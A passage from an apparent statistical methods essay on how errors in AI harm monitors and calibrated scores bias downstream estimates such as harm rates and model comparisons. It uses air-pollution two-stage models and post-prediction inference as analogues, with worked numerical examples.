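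Sondhi also used real intensive-care records from the MIMIC-IV database, with 5,000 patients in the main study and 500 in the vendor's sample. He added noise to an organ-failure score and flipped about 15% of the entries for diabetes and chronic lung disease. The correction brought every hazard ratio closer to the value from the clean data. But the noise was artificial and did not depend on whether a patient died, so the test could not show whether a real language model's errors are non-differential.

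An AI developer could divide the work in the same way, labelling a sample of conversations internally and publishing the slope matrix without releasing any transcripts. The matrix would have to cover every covariate in the researcher's model, including those measured without error. Sondhi also asks vendors to report a second matrix showing how the extracted covariates vary together. With both matrices, a researcher can work out the slopes for a model with fewer covariates, but not for one with a covariate that the vendor left out.

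The correction does not apply when a researcher uses an AI-extracted variable to choose whom to study, because patients the AI lists as diabetic differ systematically from patients who have diabetes. Flagged conversations likewise differ systematically from harmful ones. Sondhi also leaves open what to do when the AI extracts the outcome as well as the covariates.

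## Exposures predicted by a first-stage model

In studies of long-term air pollution, researchers usually have no measurements at participants' homes because the measuring stations are elsewhere, so they work in two stages. First, they use the station data to fit a model that predicts pollution from local features such as traffic, population density and distance to the city centre, often with some smoothing across nearby stations. Then they predict the exposure at each participant's home and use the predictions in a health regression.

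An AI developer does much the same when it fits a calibration to a few hundred labelled conversations and uses it to compute harm probabilities for a million others. The air-pollution literature therefore helps show how errors in the calibration affect statistics computed from those probabilities.

Szpiro and Paciorek (2013), in *Measurement error in two-stage analyses, with application to air pollution epidemiology*, give several reasons to fit the pollution model and the health model separately rather than together. A joint fit needs a nearly correct pollution model, a few unusual health records can distort its pollution predictions, and researchers want to use the same predictions in many health studies. *Efficient Bayesian inference for two-stage models in environmental epidemiology* (2025) calls the two-stage approach the "overwhelming default". *A scalable two-stage Bayesian approach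 accounting for exposure measurement error* (2024) reports that even carrying the uncertainty of the predictions into a Bayesian health model is often computationally infeasible with thousands of participants.

### Two parts of the prediction error

Suppose participant i lives at location s_i and has true exposure x_i. The pollution model uses r predictors, R(s), and least squares gives them the coefficients γ̂ from n* station measurements. The predicted exposure is ŵ(s) = R(s)γ̂. With unlimited stations, the coefficients would settle at some values γ*, and the prediction would be w*(s) = R(s)γ*. Szpiro and Paciorek split the error accordingly:

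x_i − ŵ(s_i) = [x_i − w*(s_i)] + [w*(s_i) − ŵ(s_i)]

The first bracket is the Berkson-like error, the part of the exposure that the model could not predict even with unlimited data. For example, a model that uses only traffic and population density will miss the smoke from a neighbour's wood stove. As with ordinary Berkson error, the predictions vary less than the true exposures.

The second bracket is the classical-like error, which arises because the coefficients are estimated from a limited number of stations. Like classical error, it adds variation to the predictions that is unrelated to health, but all participants share it. If the fitted traffic coefficient is 10% too high, the model overstates the contribution of traffic at every home. Adding stations reduces this error, but adding participants does not.

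The same split applies to a calibrated monitor:

| Air-pollution study | Calibrated monitor |
|---|---|
| Station measurements (n*) | Labelled conversations |
| Participants' homes (n) | Conversations in the downstream regression |
| Predictors of pollution, R(s) | Monitor score, topic and other inputs to the calibration |
| Berkson-like error | Differences in harm between conversations with the same inputs |
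| Classical-like error | Error in the calibration coefficients because labels are few |

*Efficient measurement error correction with spatially misaligned data* (Szpiro, Sheppard and Lumley, 2011) had already proved that the Berkson-like error averages to zero at each predicted value if the pollution model is correct. Szpiro and Paciorek don't assume that the model is correct. They consider wrong models "ubiquitous" because researchers often choose predictors for convenience, and they ask when a wrong model still leads to the right estimate of the health effect.

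### Two compatibility conditions

They answer with two conditions that are together sufficient when the health model is linear. Let G be the distribution of participants' homes and G* the distribution of stations.

**Condition 1.** The predictors R(s) have the same distribution whether s is drawn from G or from G*. This means that the model's predictors must have the same mix of values at the stations as at the homes.

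**Condition 2** requires the geographic part θ_k(s) of each covariate z_k in the health model to be a linear combination of the predictors, so that θ_k(s) = R(s)a_k for some coefficients a_k. In other words, the pollution model's predictors must capture all the geographic variation in the health model's covariates.

To see why the conditions matter, suppose there are unlimited stations, so that only the Berkson-like error remains. The health model is then

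y_i = β w*(s_i) + z_i β_z + [β(x_i − w*(s_i)) + ε_i]

Least squares recovers β if the bracketed term is uncorrelated with the prediction w* and the covariates z. Fitting the pollution model by least squares makes its errors uncorrelated with all its predictors, but only across the station locations. Condition 1 extends this to the homes. Under condition 2, the errors are also uncorrelated with the covariates, because the covariates' geographic parts are combinations of the same predictors.

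A small example shows how breaking Condition 1 causes bias. Suppose pollution equals the square of a traffic index, but the researchers fit a straight line. Half the stations are where the index is 0 and half where it is 1. Pollution at those stations is also 0 and 1, so the fitted line predicts pollution equal to the index. Half the participants live where the index is 1 and half where it is 2. Their true exposures are 1 and 4, but the line predicts 1 and 2. The average outcomes of the two groups differ by 3β over a predicted gap of 1, so the estimated slope is 3β instead of β. Adding more stations at index 0 and 1 would not change the line, so the bias would remain.

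*Design of an Air Pollution Monitoring Campaign in Beijing* calls such a systematic difference between stations and homes "spatial incompatibility". The same problem arises for a monitor when the labelled sample has a different mix of scores or topics from the traffic, for example because reviewers mostly read flagged conversations. A random sample of the traffic satisfies Condition 1.

Condition 2 resembles the rule that the covariates in the two models must match, but it is less strict. Household income, for example, consists of a neighbourhood average and the household's deviation from it. If poorer neighbourhoods have more pollution than the model predicts and the health regression adjusts for income, the pollution coefficient is biased, as in the earlier example of older workers who get the dustier tasks. Adding neighbourhood income to the pollution model removes this bias. The pollution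 model can omit the household's deviation, because Szpiro and Paciorek assume it is unrelated to exposure.

They tested both conditions in simulations with 500 participants, a true slope of 1 and 1,000 simulated datasets per scenario. Pollution varied along a line, and they modeled it with a flexible curve fitted to data from 1,000 stations, enough to make the classical-like error negligible. When participants were spread evenly along the line but stations were a tenth as dense in the middle third as in the outer thirds, curves with 5 or 9 parameters gave slopes that were clearly too large. With 13 parameters the bias disappeared, because the curve could follow nearly all of the true pattern. When the health model included a covariate that the pollution model lacked, the slopes were too small, again mainly with 5 and 9 parameters.

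### The price of a flexible model

A more flexible model leaves less Berkson-like error, and a model that captured the whole predictable pattern would not need the conditions at all. But each additional parameter can increase the classical-like error. Szpiro and Paciorek derive a simple formula for the resulting bias:

bias ≈ −β × (r − 2) × noise variance / (n* × signal)

The noise variance is the variance of the station measurements around the model's predictions. The signal is the average squared predicted exposure across the homes. The formula is a large-sample approximation that requires a correct pollution model, stations and homes with the same distribution, unlimited participants, and a health regression with no covariates or intercept.

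Most of the bias arises as it does with classical error, because each fitted coefficient adds a little false variation to the predictions, which shrinks the slope. The "−2" reflects an effect in the opposite direction. For example, with a single parameter, the estimated slope is βγ/γ̂, and the average of 1/γ̂ is larger than 1/γ, so the bias is away from zero.

With a noise-to-signal ratio of 1 and 200 measurements, a model with 12 parameters gives a bias of −10/200, or −5%, and one with 52 parameters gives −50/200, or −25%. The classical-like error also gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 7% of β in both cases, according to a companion formula for the variance. The bias is smaller than that standard deviation with 12 parameters, but about three and a half times as large with 52.

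For a monitor, r is the number of coefficients in the calibration. Suppose a developer has 300 labels and the same noise-to-signal ratio. A calibration with one slope for the score and a separate intercept for each of six topics has 7 coefficients, and the formula gives a bias of −1.7%. With a separate intercept and slope for each of 20 topics, the calibration has 40 coefficients and the bias is about −13%.

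Szpiro and Paciorek correct the bias with a more general formula that allows for covariates and a wrong pollution model. They divide the health estimate by 1 + b, where b is the estimated relative bias. They estimate the standard error with a bootstrap that resamples stations and participants separately.

They tested this correction on the simulated line with 200 stations. The pollution models predicted only 25% to 35% of the variance in exposure, and without correction the 95% intervals contained the true slope in 45% to 80% of datasets. Coverage came close to 95% only when they used both the bias correction and the bootstrap.

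The correction worked less well when the stations were clustered. In a two-dimensional simulation with 600 participants, 125 stations formed 25 clusters of five. On the harder of two pollution maps, a smooth surface with 5 degrees of freedom (about 5 parameters) gave a bias of −12.5%, which the correction reduced to −4.9%. A surface with 10 degrees of freedom predicted pollution better, but its bias was still −6.1% after correction, and its bootstrap standard errors were more than 50% too large. Szpiro and Paciorek explain that 125 clustered stations provide only about 25 separate locations for estimating the surface.

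Human labels often come in clusters too. The 350 human ratings in the Claude study by Sharma and colleagues came from 50 conversations, so the effective sample size for calibration is closer to 50.

### Nitrogen oxides and the heart in Baltimore

Szpiro and Paciorek then applied the method to MESA Air, a study of air pollution and heart disease in six US metropolitan areas. They related nitrogen oxide levels at the homes of 625 Baltimore participants to the mass of the heart's left ventricle relative to body size. The nitrogen oxide measurements came from 93 locations.

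Under these conditions, they dropped one cluster of measuring locations because it was far from any participant. They also removed a predictor used in an earlier pollution model, the density of intensive land use, because its values at the measuring locations differed greatly from those at the homes.

The table shows the estimated increase in ventricular mass, in grams per square metre of body surface, for an extra 10 parts per billion of nitrogen oxides, with standard errors in brackets. R² is the share of the variance in pollution that the model explained at locations not used to fit it.

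| Pollution model | R² | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic predictors only | 0.60 | 0.66 (0.62) | 0.68 (0.68) |
| Plus smooth surface, 5 degrees of freedom | 0.68 | 0.68 (0.55) | 0.69 (0.67) |
| Plus smooth surface, 10 degrees of freedom | 0.41 | 0.79 (0.69) | 0.85 (0.78) |

Before correction, the health estimate from the surface with 5 degrees of freedom seemed more precise than the estimate from the geographic predictors alone, but after correction the two were almost equally precise. None of the estimates differs clearly from zero, so the example illustrates the method better than the effect of pollution.

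### Errors that neighbours share

Even when the bias is negligible, prediction errors can make the standard error much too small. In *A National Prediction Model for PM2.5 Component Exposures*, Bergen, Sheppard and colleagues (2013) predicted exposure to four components of fine particles for 5,298 participants in six US cities. They then related each component to the thickness of the carotid artery wall, a marker of early atherosclerosis.

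Their pollution model combined geographic predictors with kriging, which adjusts each prediction towards measurements at nearby stations. To correct the standard errors, they repeatedly simulated new station and health data, drew new pollution-model coefficients from their estimated distribution, and recomputed the health effect.

| Component | R² of pollution model | Uncorrected standard error | Corrected standard error |
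|---|---|---|---|
| Elemental carbon | 0.82 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Organic carbon | 0.69 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Silicon | 0.62 | 0.081 | 0.127 |
| Sulphur | 0.95 | 0.017 | 0.025 |

The standard errors for silicon and sulphur grew by about 50%, although both associations remained statistically significant. The estimated health effects were unchanged to three decimal places. The standard errors were almost the same when Bergen and colleagues held the pollution model's coefficients fixed, so the increase came from the Berkson-like error.

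Silicon and sulphur have strong regional patterns, and kriging improved their predictions considerably. But the remaining errors were similar for people who lived near each other. If sulphur is higher than predicted in one district, it is higher for all the participants there, and their health outcomes deviate together. An ordinary standard error is calculated as if those deviations were independent. The carbon components had little regional pattern, so their errors were nearly independent.

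Sulphur had the most accurate predictions of the four, so a high R² does not guarantee correct standard errors. A monitor's errors can cluster in the same way. If it misses one jailbreak template (a reusable prompt for getting around a model's safeguards), it will probably miss most conversations that use the template. A downstream regression should then group conversations by template or user when computing standard errors.

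### When better predictions give a worse estimate

Researchers usually choose the pollution model that predicts best. *Does More Accurate Exposure Prediction Necessarily Improve Health Effect Estimates?* (Szpiro, Paciorek and Sheppard, 2011) showed that this can make the health estimate worse. The paper simulated 10,000 participants and 100 stations, with pollution that depended on three geographic features. All three features varied equally across homes, but across stations the third had a variance of 0.1 instead of 1. This lower variance is realistic for a feature like traffic near the home, since regulators often place stations away from roads.

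They compared the correct pollution model with one that left out the third feature, in 80,000 simulated datasets. The true health effect was 2.

| | All three features | Third feature left out |
|---|---|---|
| R² at participants' homes | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation of the health estimate | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Coverage of uncorrected 95% intervals | 26% | 46% |

The correct model gave a less precise health estimate even though it predicted exposure much better, including at the homes, so overfitting in the usual sense was not the cause. Coverage was poor for both models because the standard errors ignored the error in the predictions.

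The two parts of the error explain this result. Leaving out the third feature adds a Berkson error that differs from person to person and largely averages out over 10,000 participants. Including the feature requires estimating its coefficient from stations where it hardly varies. The true coefficient was 4, the same as for the other two features, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 1.37.

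Suppose the estimate comes out one standard deviation too high, at 5.37, and the other two are exactly right. With unlimited participants, the estimated health effect is the true effect times the covariance of predicted and true exposure, divided by the variance of the predictions:

2 × (4² + 4² + 4 × 5.37) / (4² + 4² + 5.37²) ≈ 1.76

The estimate is 12% too low, and adding participants would not correct it. With only 100 participants, the correct model gave the more precise health estimate, because the Berkson error averaged out less. The correct model also did better when the third feature varied as much across stations as across homes. Its health estimate then had a standard deviation of 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the other model.

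A developer could run into the same problem by adding the length of an agent's run to a calibration when nearly all the labelled runs are short. The calibrated score might predict harm better on live traffic but give a less reliable slope. *Optimal-Design Domain-Adaptation for Exposure Prediction in Two-Stage Epidemiological Studies* (2021) proposes choosing the first-stage model to keep the error in the second-stage estimate small, rather than to predict exposure accurately.

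### Why ordinary regression calibration had mixed results

Using a pollution model's predictions in a health regression is already a form of regression calibration, since the model estimates the expected exposure at each home. Some researchers added a second calibration step, in which they compared predictions with measurements at held-out stations and used the comparison to correct the health estimate as if the predictions had classical error.

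Szpiro, Sheppard and Lumley tested this in simulations with 450 stations and 2,000 outcome measurements. Without correction, the bias was below 1% of the true slope, but the standard errors were too small and the 95% intervals covered the true slope only 78% of the time. Regression calibration with 50 extra stations raised coverage to 93%, but it also raised the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.027 to 0.075. The bootstrap that Bergen and colleagues later used gave 96% coverage and left the standard deviation at 0.027.

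Regression calibration did badly here because there was almost no bias to remove, and estimating the correction from 50 stations added a lot of noise. It also assumes independent errors, but participants share the classical-like error and neighbours share much of the Berkson-like error.

A raw monitor score is different because nobody has fitted it to true harm in the traffic under study. The earlier examples showed that a slope on raw flags can be less than half the true slope, so a first calibration may be well worth the added noise. But once a developer has a well-fitted calibrated score, a second calibration on a small set of new labels could add more error than it removes.

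### Where the comparison with monitors breaks down

Epidemiologists can resample their stations and refit the pollution model, but researchers can't resample the training data and repeat the pretraining of a monitor's language model. *Spatial measurement error and correction by spatial SIMEX in linear regression models* (Alexeeff, Carroll and Coull, 2015) develops a correction for pollution models too complex to provide uncertainties for their parameters. The correction adds increasing amounts of artificial error to the predictions, tracks how the health estimate changes, and extrapolates back to zero error. But its standard errors still require refitting the pollution model to resampled stations.

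The problem is smaller if the researcher treats the finished monitor as a fixed instrument. Its score is then another predictor in R, like distance to a road, and the calibration is the only first-stage model. Errors left over from the monitor's training become part of the Berkson-like error, which does not bias a linear downstream regression if both compatibility conditions hold. The researcher can resample the labels and refit the calibration as usual, but the resulting interval applies only to that monitor.

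Least squares ensures that a model's errors are uncorrelated with its predictions, but kriging does not. Alexeeff and colleagues, who used kriging to predict pollution, found that a wrong model can leave a bias that remains even with unlimited data. Raw scores from a language model that has only been prompted to rate harm also lack the least squares guarantee.

Tuning the monitor itself on the labels is harder to handle. The (r − 2) formula assumes an ordinary least-squares fit with far fewer parameters than measurements, so it does not apply to a network with millions of parameters and 300 labels. A full bootstrap would have to repeat the tuning for every resample. It takes less computation to tune on one part of the labels and calibrate on the rest, so that the monitor is again fixed during calibration.

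**Yes-or-no harm.** The simple bias formula assumes the noise has the same variance everywhere. This assumption fails when harm is a yes-or-no outcome, which is also why the earlier sample-size calculation failed for the monitor with a 1% false-positive rate.

For that monitor's flag, the noise-to-signal ratio is about 1.8, where the signal is now the variance of the calibrated score because the regression has an intercept. With 200 random labels, the simple variance formula implies that error in the calibration gives the slope a standard deviation of about 10% of β. But only three or four of the 200 labelled conversations would be flagged, and those account for about two thirds of the noise. Allowing for this raises the standard deviation to nearly 60% of β. Szpiro and Paciorek's more general correction allows for uneven noise, but it also requires a larger sample than three or four flagged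 conversations.

Logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no data, makes the calibration errors uncorrelated with the inputs. But if the model is wrong, the errors may still be correlated with the predicted probabilities, because those are a nonlinear function of the inputs. The argument for the compatibility conditions then no longer holds. A linear calibration avoids this problem, although it may predict some probabilities below 0 or above 1.

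## Scores used as the outcome in harm rates and model comparisons

Regression calibration corrects errors in an exposure, but in harm rates and model comparisons, harm is the outcome. An error that causes no problems in an exposure can bias a comparison when it is in the outcome. Epidemiologists occasionally face the same situation. *Statistical issues related to dietary intake as the response variable*, for example, discusses a trial of a sodium-lowering diet whose outcome, sodium intake, is hard to measure accurately.

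### How the role changes the effect of each error

Let D be the explanatory variable, for example 1 for items from model A and 0 for items from model B. If average true harm is α + βD, then β is the difference between the models' harm rates.

With classical error, the recorded outcome is H + U, where the noise U is unrelated to both H and D. The noise makes the estimate less precise, but the slope on D is still β because cov(D, H + U) = cov(D, H). Error in an exposure shrinks the slope by inflating the denominator, but here the denominator is var(D), which contains no error.

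With Berkson error, H = M + U, where M is the predicted harm and U is unrelated to M. The slope of M on D is

cov(D, M) / var(D) = β − cov(D, U) / var(D)

Although U is unrelated to M, it can still be related to D. If model A is more harmful than B in ways that the predictions miss, U is higher on average for A, and the estimated difference is too small.

| | Error in the exposure | Error in the outcome |
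|---|---|---|
| Classical | Slope shrinks | Slope is correct but less precise |
| Berkson | Slope is correct but less precise | Slope usually shrinks |

Hyslop and Imbens (2001), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, described this reversal for data that are optimal predictions of the true values. Nalewaik (2008), in *Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression*, found in macroeconomic data that an outcome lacking part of the true signal also leaves less scatter around the regression line, so ordinary standard errors overstate the precision of the shrunken estimate.

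### One overall rate

For a single harm rate, a calibrated score works well. The average of m(S, Z) over a population is the average of the expected harm at each score, which equals the population's harm rate:

E[m(S, Z)] = E[E(H | S, Z)] = E(H)

The first invented monitor flagged 575 of 10,000 conversations (5.75%) when 100 (1%) were harmful. Assigning each conversation the probability of harm for its group, flagged or unflagged, gives 80 expected harmful conversations among the flagged and 20 among the rest, so the estimated rate is 1%.

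This result doesn't require the calibration to include any particular covariate, but it applies only to the whole population that supplied the labels, not to each model, topic or month within it.

### Comparing two models

Suppose models A and B have true harm rates of 2% and 1% and handle 10,000 conversations each. The monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% for both.

Model A has 200 harmful conversations. The monitor flags 160 of them and 98 of the 9,800 harmless ones, or 258 in total. Model B has 100 harmful conversations, and the monitor flags 80 of them and 99 harmless ones, or 179 in total.

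The developer calibrates the flag on both models together. Of the 437 flagged conversations, 240 are harmful, which is 54.9%. Of the 19,563 unflagged ones, 60 are harmful, which is 0.307%. Applying these probabilities to each model gives:

- Model A: (258 × 0.549 + 9,742 × 0.00307) / 10,000 = 1.72%
- Model B: (179 × 0.549 + 9,821 × 0.00307) / 10,000 = 1.28%

The average of the two rates is 1.5%, which is correct. But the gap between the models has fallen from 1 percentage point to 0.43 (before rounding), so the calibrated scores give a worse comparison than the raw flags.

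| | Model A | Model B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 2.00% | 1.00% | 1.00 |
| Share flagged | 2.58% | 1.79% | 0.79 |
| Pooled calibration | 1.72% | 1.28% | 0.43 |
| Calibration within each model | 2.00% | 1.00% | 1.00 |

The raw gap is 0.79 points because one extra harmful conversation adds 0.80 flags and removes 0.01 false positives. The pooled calibration then multiplies this gap by 0.546, the difference between the two harm probabilities.

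This happens because the calibration left out which model wrote the conversation. A flag is correct 62% of the time for model A and 45% of the time for model B, because harm is more common in A. The pooled calibration assigns a 54.9% probability of harm to a flag on either model, so it moves each model's rate towards the overall average.

Crossley, Levell and Poupakis (2019), in *Regression with an Imputed Dependent Variable*, give a general formula for this shrinkage. They studied how income or wealth affects household spending when surveys with good income data record only part of spending. Economists often use a second survey to predict total spending from food spending, with the predictions as the outcome. If food spending depends on income only through total spending, the estimated slope is the true slope multiplied by the R² of the prediction model. Food typically explains 50% to 70%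 of the variance in total spending, so the estimated slope is 30% to 50% too small.

In the two-model example, the flag explains 43.1% of the variance in true harm, which is why the estimated gap is 0.43 points. The shrinkage gets worse as harm becomes rarer. If the true rates were 0.2% and 0.1%, the same monitor would explain only 8.5% of the variance, and the pooled calibration would estimate nearly equal rates of 0.154% and 0.146%.

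Similarly, a calibration pooled over a year makes a rising trend in harm look flatter, and one pooled over topics makes dangerous topics look more like safe ones.

### Two repairs and their cost in labels

The most direct fix is to calibrate within each model, using m(S, D) instead of m(S). The average of m(S, D) among model A's conversations is then A's harm rate, by the same argument as for a single overall rate. Calibration has to include the outcome model's other covariates when the score is an exposure, and it also has to include the variable the researcher wants to compare when the score is an outcome.

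Crossley and colleagues could not do this because the survey with total spending lacked the data on income. Crossley and colleagues instead divide the shrunken slope by the R² of the prediction model. With a single predictor, this gives exactly the same answer as regressing the predictor on the truth and inverting the result. For a monitor, the inverted formula is

corrected gap = raw gap in flags / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

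In the example, this is 0.79 / 0.79, or 1 point. The formula needs only pooled estimates of sensitivity and the false-positive rate, but it fails when a monitor's error rates differ between models.

The two repairs need very different numbers of labels. Suppose the developer labels 500 random conversations from each model and has so many scored conversations that the flag rates are exact. Standard approximations then give:

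| Method | Expected gap in points | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled calibration | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Pooled calibration divided by R² | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Calibration within each model | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Labels alone, without the monitor | 1.00 | 0.77 |

The pooled calibration has the smallest standard error, but its 95% interval would be about 0.27 to 0.60, which excludes the true gap. Gronsbell, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Another look at statistical inference with machine learning-imputed data*, warn that using predictions in place of true outcomes can make researchers more confident in wrong answers.

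Dividing by R² needs few labels because it assumes that the monitor makes the same errors on both models. Calibration within each model doesn't need that assumption, but it has to estimate each model's harm rate from that model's own labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 1-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 1,300 labels per model, compared with about 2,300 without the monitor. Comparing ten models would require ten such samples.

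A linear calibration with a shared slope for the score and a separate intercept for each model also gives the correct rates, but it reduces labeling only slightly because estimating each intercept still requires labels from that model.

### Post-prediction inference

In *Methods for correcting inference based on outcomes predicted by machine learning*, Wang, McCormick and Leek (2020) proposed a correction for predicted outcomes that they called post-prediction inference. They observed that a simple model often describes how the true outcome relates to the prediction, even when the prediction model is very complicated.

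Their method fits this "relationship model" to labelled data. It then simulates many sets of outcomes for the unlabelled data, fits the intended regression to each set, and takes the median coefficient. For continuous outcomes, a formula can also be used. It multiplies the slope estimated with predictions as the outcome by the slope from regressing true outcomes on predictions.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on causes of death, which researchers in many countries have to infer from interviews with relatives. They used records of deaths with a known cause and an algorithm that assigned one of 12 broad causes. They related the causes to eight characteristics, such as age and tobacco use, in 980 deaths. The typical error in the coefficients, relative to those based on the true causes, was 0.46 when they used the algorithm's answers directly and 0.24 after correction.

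But the relationship model's only input is the prediction, so it is a pooled calibration. It would simulate harm in 54.9% of flagged conversations for each AI model, and a linear regression on the simulated outcomes would give an average gap of 0.43 points between the two.

Motwani and Witten (2023), in *Revisiting inference after prediction*, proved that the method generally estimates the wrong quantity. It estimates the right one if the prediction equals the true average outcome given all its inputs, and those inputs include the variable under study. But in that case the uncorrected predictions also give the right slope.

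The problem was easy to miss in small samples. Motwani and Witten repeated one of the original simulations with 300 observations in each dataset, and the method's p-values again looked correct. Larger samples produced too many false positives. More data reduced the standard error but not the bias, so the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

McCormick and Leek then helped revise their method. In *A Moment-Based Generalization to Post-Prediction Inference*, Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025) identify its unstated assumption that the relationship model's errors are uncorrelated with the explanatory variables. The revised method estimates this correlation in the labelled sample and adds back what the original left out. In the two-model example, the harm rate in labelled conversations would be 0.28 points higher than the pooled calibration predicts for A and 0.28 points lower for B.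 Adding these differences to the predicted rates restores the 1-point gap.

They compared the versions in simulations with 500 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled observations. In the hardest setting, the predictions came from a random forest that failed to separate the effects of two correlated variables. The table shows the results when the true effect was zero.

| Method | Bias | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average interval width |
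|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions used as true outcomes | 0.495 | 0% | 0.110 |
| Original method | 0.149 | 15% | 0.202 |
| Revised method | 0.001 | 92% | 0.286 |
| Labelled data alone | 0.001 | 94% | 0.203 |

The revision removed the bias, but its intervals were about 40% wider than those from the labelled data alone. In a setting with better predictions, they were about 20% narrower. Prediction-powered inference also corrects an estimate using the prediction errors in a random labelled sample, and its newer versions give poor predictions less weight.

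### One wealth map for many studies

All these repairs except division by R² need labels from each group in the comparison. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2026) tried to avoid needing such labels in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*. They wanted a map of wealth in Africa, predicted from satellite images, that other researchers could use to evaluate many aid programmes without new household surveys.

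The survey data covered about 69,000 clusters of 20 to 30 households in 30 countries. A neural network predicted each cluster's average score on a wealth index from 0 to 100. Each run used three of five parts of the data to train the network, one to calibrate it, and one to imitate later studies.

The predictions had an R² of about 0.75 on new clusters, but they were too high for poor places and too low for rich ones. On average, a 1-point difference in true wealth corresponded to a 0.79-point difference in the predictions. A programme that raised wealth by 5 points would therefore seem to raise it by about 4.

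The simpler of their two corrections fits a line to the calibration data, with the prediction as the outcome and true wealth as the explanatory variable:

average prediction = k × true wealth + m

Each corrected value is then (prediction − m) / k. For a monitor's flag, m is the false-positive rate and k is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, so this is the same correction used in the formula for the gap in flags.

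The other correction doesn't assume that predictions shrink equally everywhere. It uses Tweedie's formula, a result from statistics about values observed with normally distributed noise:

corrected value = prediction − σ² × (slope of the log density of predictions)

Here σ² is the variance of the prediction errors, and the density describes how common each predicted value is. Where predictions become rarer as wealth increases, the slope is negative and the correction raises them; where they become more common, it lowers them. If the predictions are normally distributed, the correction stretches them away from their mean. The derivation assumes normal errors with the same variance everywhere, so it doesn't apply directly to yes-or-no harm.

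Pettersson and colleagues simulated programmes with known effects and measured how much the estimated effect rose for each unit of true effect. It rose by 0.54 with raw predictions, 1.01 with the linear correction and 1.00 with Tweedie's formula. Changing the network's training to discourage shrinkage, an approach from earlier research, gave 0.64.

They then used real projects by the World Bank and the Chinese government. For each funder and type of project, they compared surveyed wealth in districts with and without such projects, three to eight years later, and checked whether the predictions gave the same difference. The average discrepancy was 0.69 index points with raw predictions and 0.57 after Tweedie's correction. It was 0.73 for prediction-powered inference with new labels for 10% of the later data, though this method did better than Tweedie's correction when there were many more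 labels. These comparisons test whether the predictions reproduce survey differences. They don't show whether aid works, because the districts may have differed before the projects began.

Both corrections assume that places with the same true wealth have the same average prediction whether or not they had a project. If a project built a road that made a district look richer from above without raising incomes, the corrected map would still show an increase in wealth from the project.

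An AI developer could similarly publish k and m for its monitor, so that outside researchers could compare topics or user groups without reading any conversations. For the example monitor, a flagged conversation would have a corrected value of 1.25 and an unflagged one −0.013. Neither value is a possible probability, but averaging them over a model's conversations gives the correct harm rate for that model. Researchers would still need the ordinary calibrated score to use harm as an exposure.

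### The share of customers above a threshold

Some safety figures depend on the spread of harm rates rather than their average. A developer might want to know how many of its business customers have a harm rate above 4%, for example to decide how many accounts to investigate.

Suppose 90% of customers have a harm rate of 1%, the other 10% have a rate of 5%, and each customer has 10,000 conversations. With the same monitor and a pooled calibration, the estimated rate is about 1.2% for the low-rate customers and about 2.9% for the high-rate customers. The overall average of 1.4% is correct, but no customer's estimate is above 4%, even though 10% of customers have a true rate of 5%.

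Calibrated values vary less than the true values because they include only the variation that the score can explain. Calibrating separately for each customer would solve this, but few developers could label enough conversations for every customer.

Crossley and colleagues compared several ways of predicting an outcome in 10,000 simulated datasets, using a predictor with an R² of 0.56. They checked the mean and variance of the predicted values, and the slope from a regression with those values as the outcome.

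| | Mean | Variance | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain predictions | 1.00 | 2.78 | 0.56 |
| Predictions plus random errors | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.56 |
| Predictions divided by R² | 1.81 | 9.05 | 1.00 |

Adding random errors to the predictions restores the variance, so it can help estimate how many values lie above a threshold. But it doesn't correct the slope, and it can't show *which* customers are above the threshold because the errors are random.

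Dividing by R² corrects the slope but spreads the values too widely. Stretching the predictions around their mean instead keeps the mean correct but leaves the variance at 9.05. The customers' corrected flag rates are also too spread out when each customer has little traffic. With 10,000 conversations per customer, the corrected rates would be close to the true 1% and 5%, but with only 50, about 6% of the customers with a true rate of 1% would appear to be above 4% by chance.

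Crossley and colleagues therefore advise data providers to choose a method of prediction that suits the intended use.

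## When monitor errors depend on the system or the outcome

Regression calibration requires the monitor's errors to be unrelated to the outcome among items with the same true harm. Dividing the difference in flag rates between two AI models by the monitor's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate estimates the difference in their harm rates, but only if errors among such items are unrelated to which model is being monitored. Both conditions are forms of non-differential error. If the relevant condition fails, scoring more conversations doesn't remove the bias.

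### The premise in each role

When the score is the exposure, the premise is that S is independent of the outcome Y given H and Z:

P(S = s | H, Z, Y) = P(S = s | H, Z) for every score s

For a flag and a yes-or-no outcome, this means that among items with the same covariates, the flag's sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same whether or not the outcome occurred.

When the score is the outcome, let D be the explanatory variable, such as which AI model wrote the item. The premise is then

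P(S = s | H, D) = P(S = s | H) for every score s

so sensitivity and the false-positive rate must be equal in all the groups that the researcher compares. Precision can still differ.

In both roles, the score must be related to the other variable only through true harm. Whether this holds depends on both the monitor and the statistic being estimated. For example, a monitor with equal error rates on two AI models may still raise more false alarms on conversations that contain a complaint.

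*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies this idea to tests that compare a new version of a system with the old one. If a judge's error rates differ between the versions, the difference biases the comparison. Human labels from both versions can estimate or at least bound that bias.

### Why timing matters

Boe and colleagues consider the premise reasonable for a diet questionnaire that people fill in before any diagnosis, since those who later develop hypertension probably misreport their potassium intake in much the same way as others. If patients instead described their past diet after a diagnosis, some might blame particular foods, and their errors would differ from those of healthy people. *Long-Term Ambient Residential Traffic–Related Exposures and Measurement Error–Adjusted Risk*, a study of lung cancer in the Netherlands, relies on a similar argument. The researchers measured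 exposure objectively before following participants to see who developed cancer.

A monitor usually reads the finished transcript, which may contain the outcome itself, such as a complaint or a user's announcement that they are giving up. Users may be complaining about a slow or unhelpful answer rather than harm, so a monitor that treats every complaint as a sign of harm will raise false alarms on those conversations.

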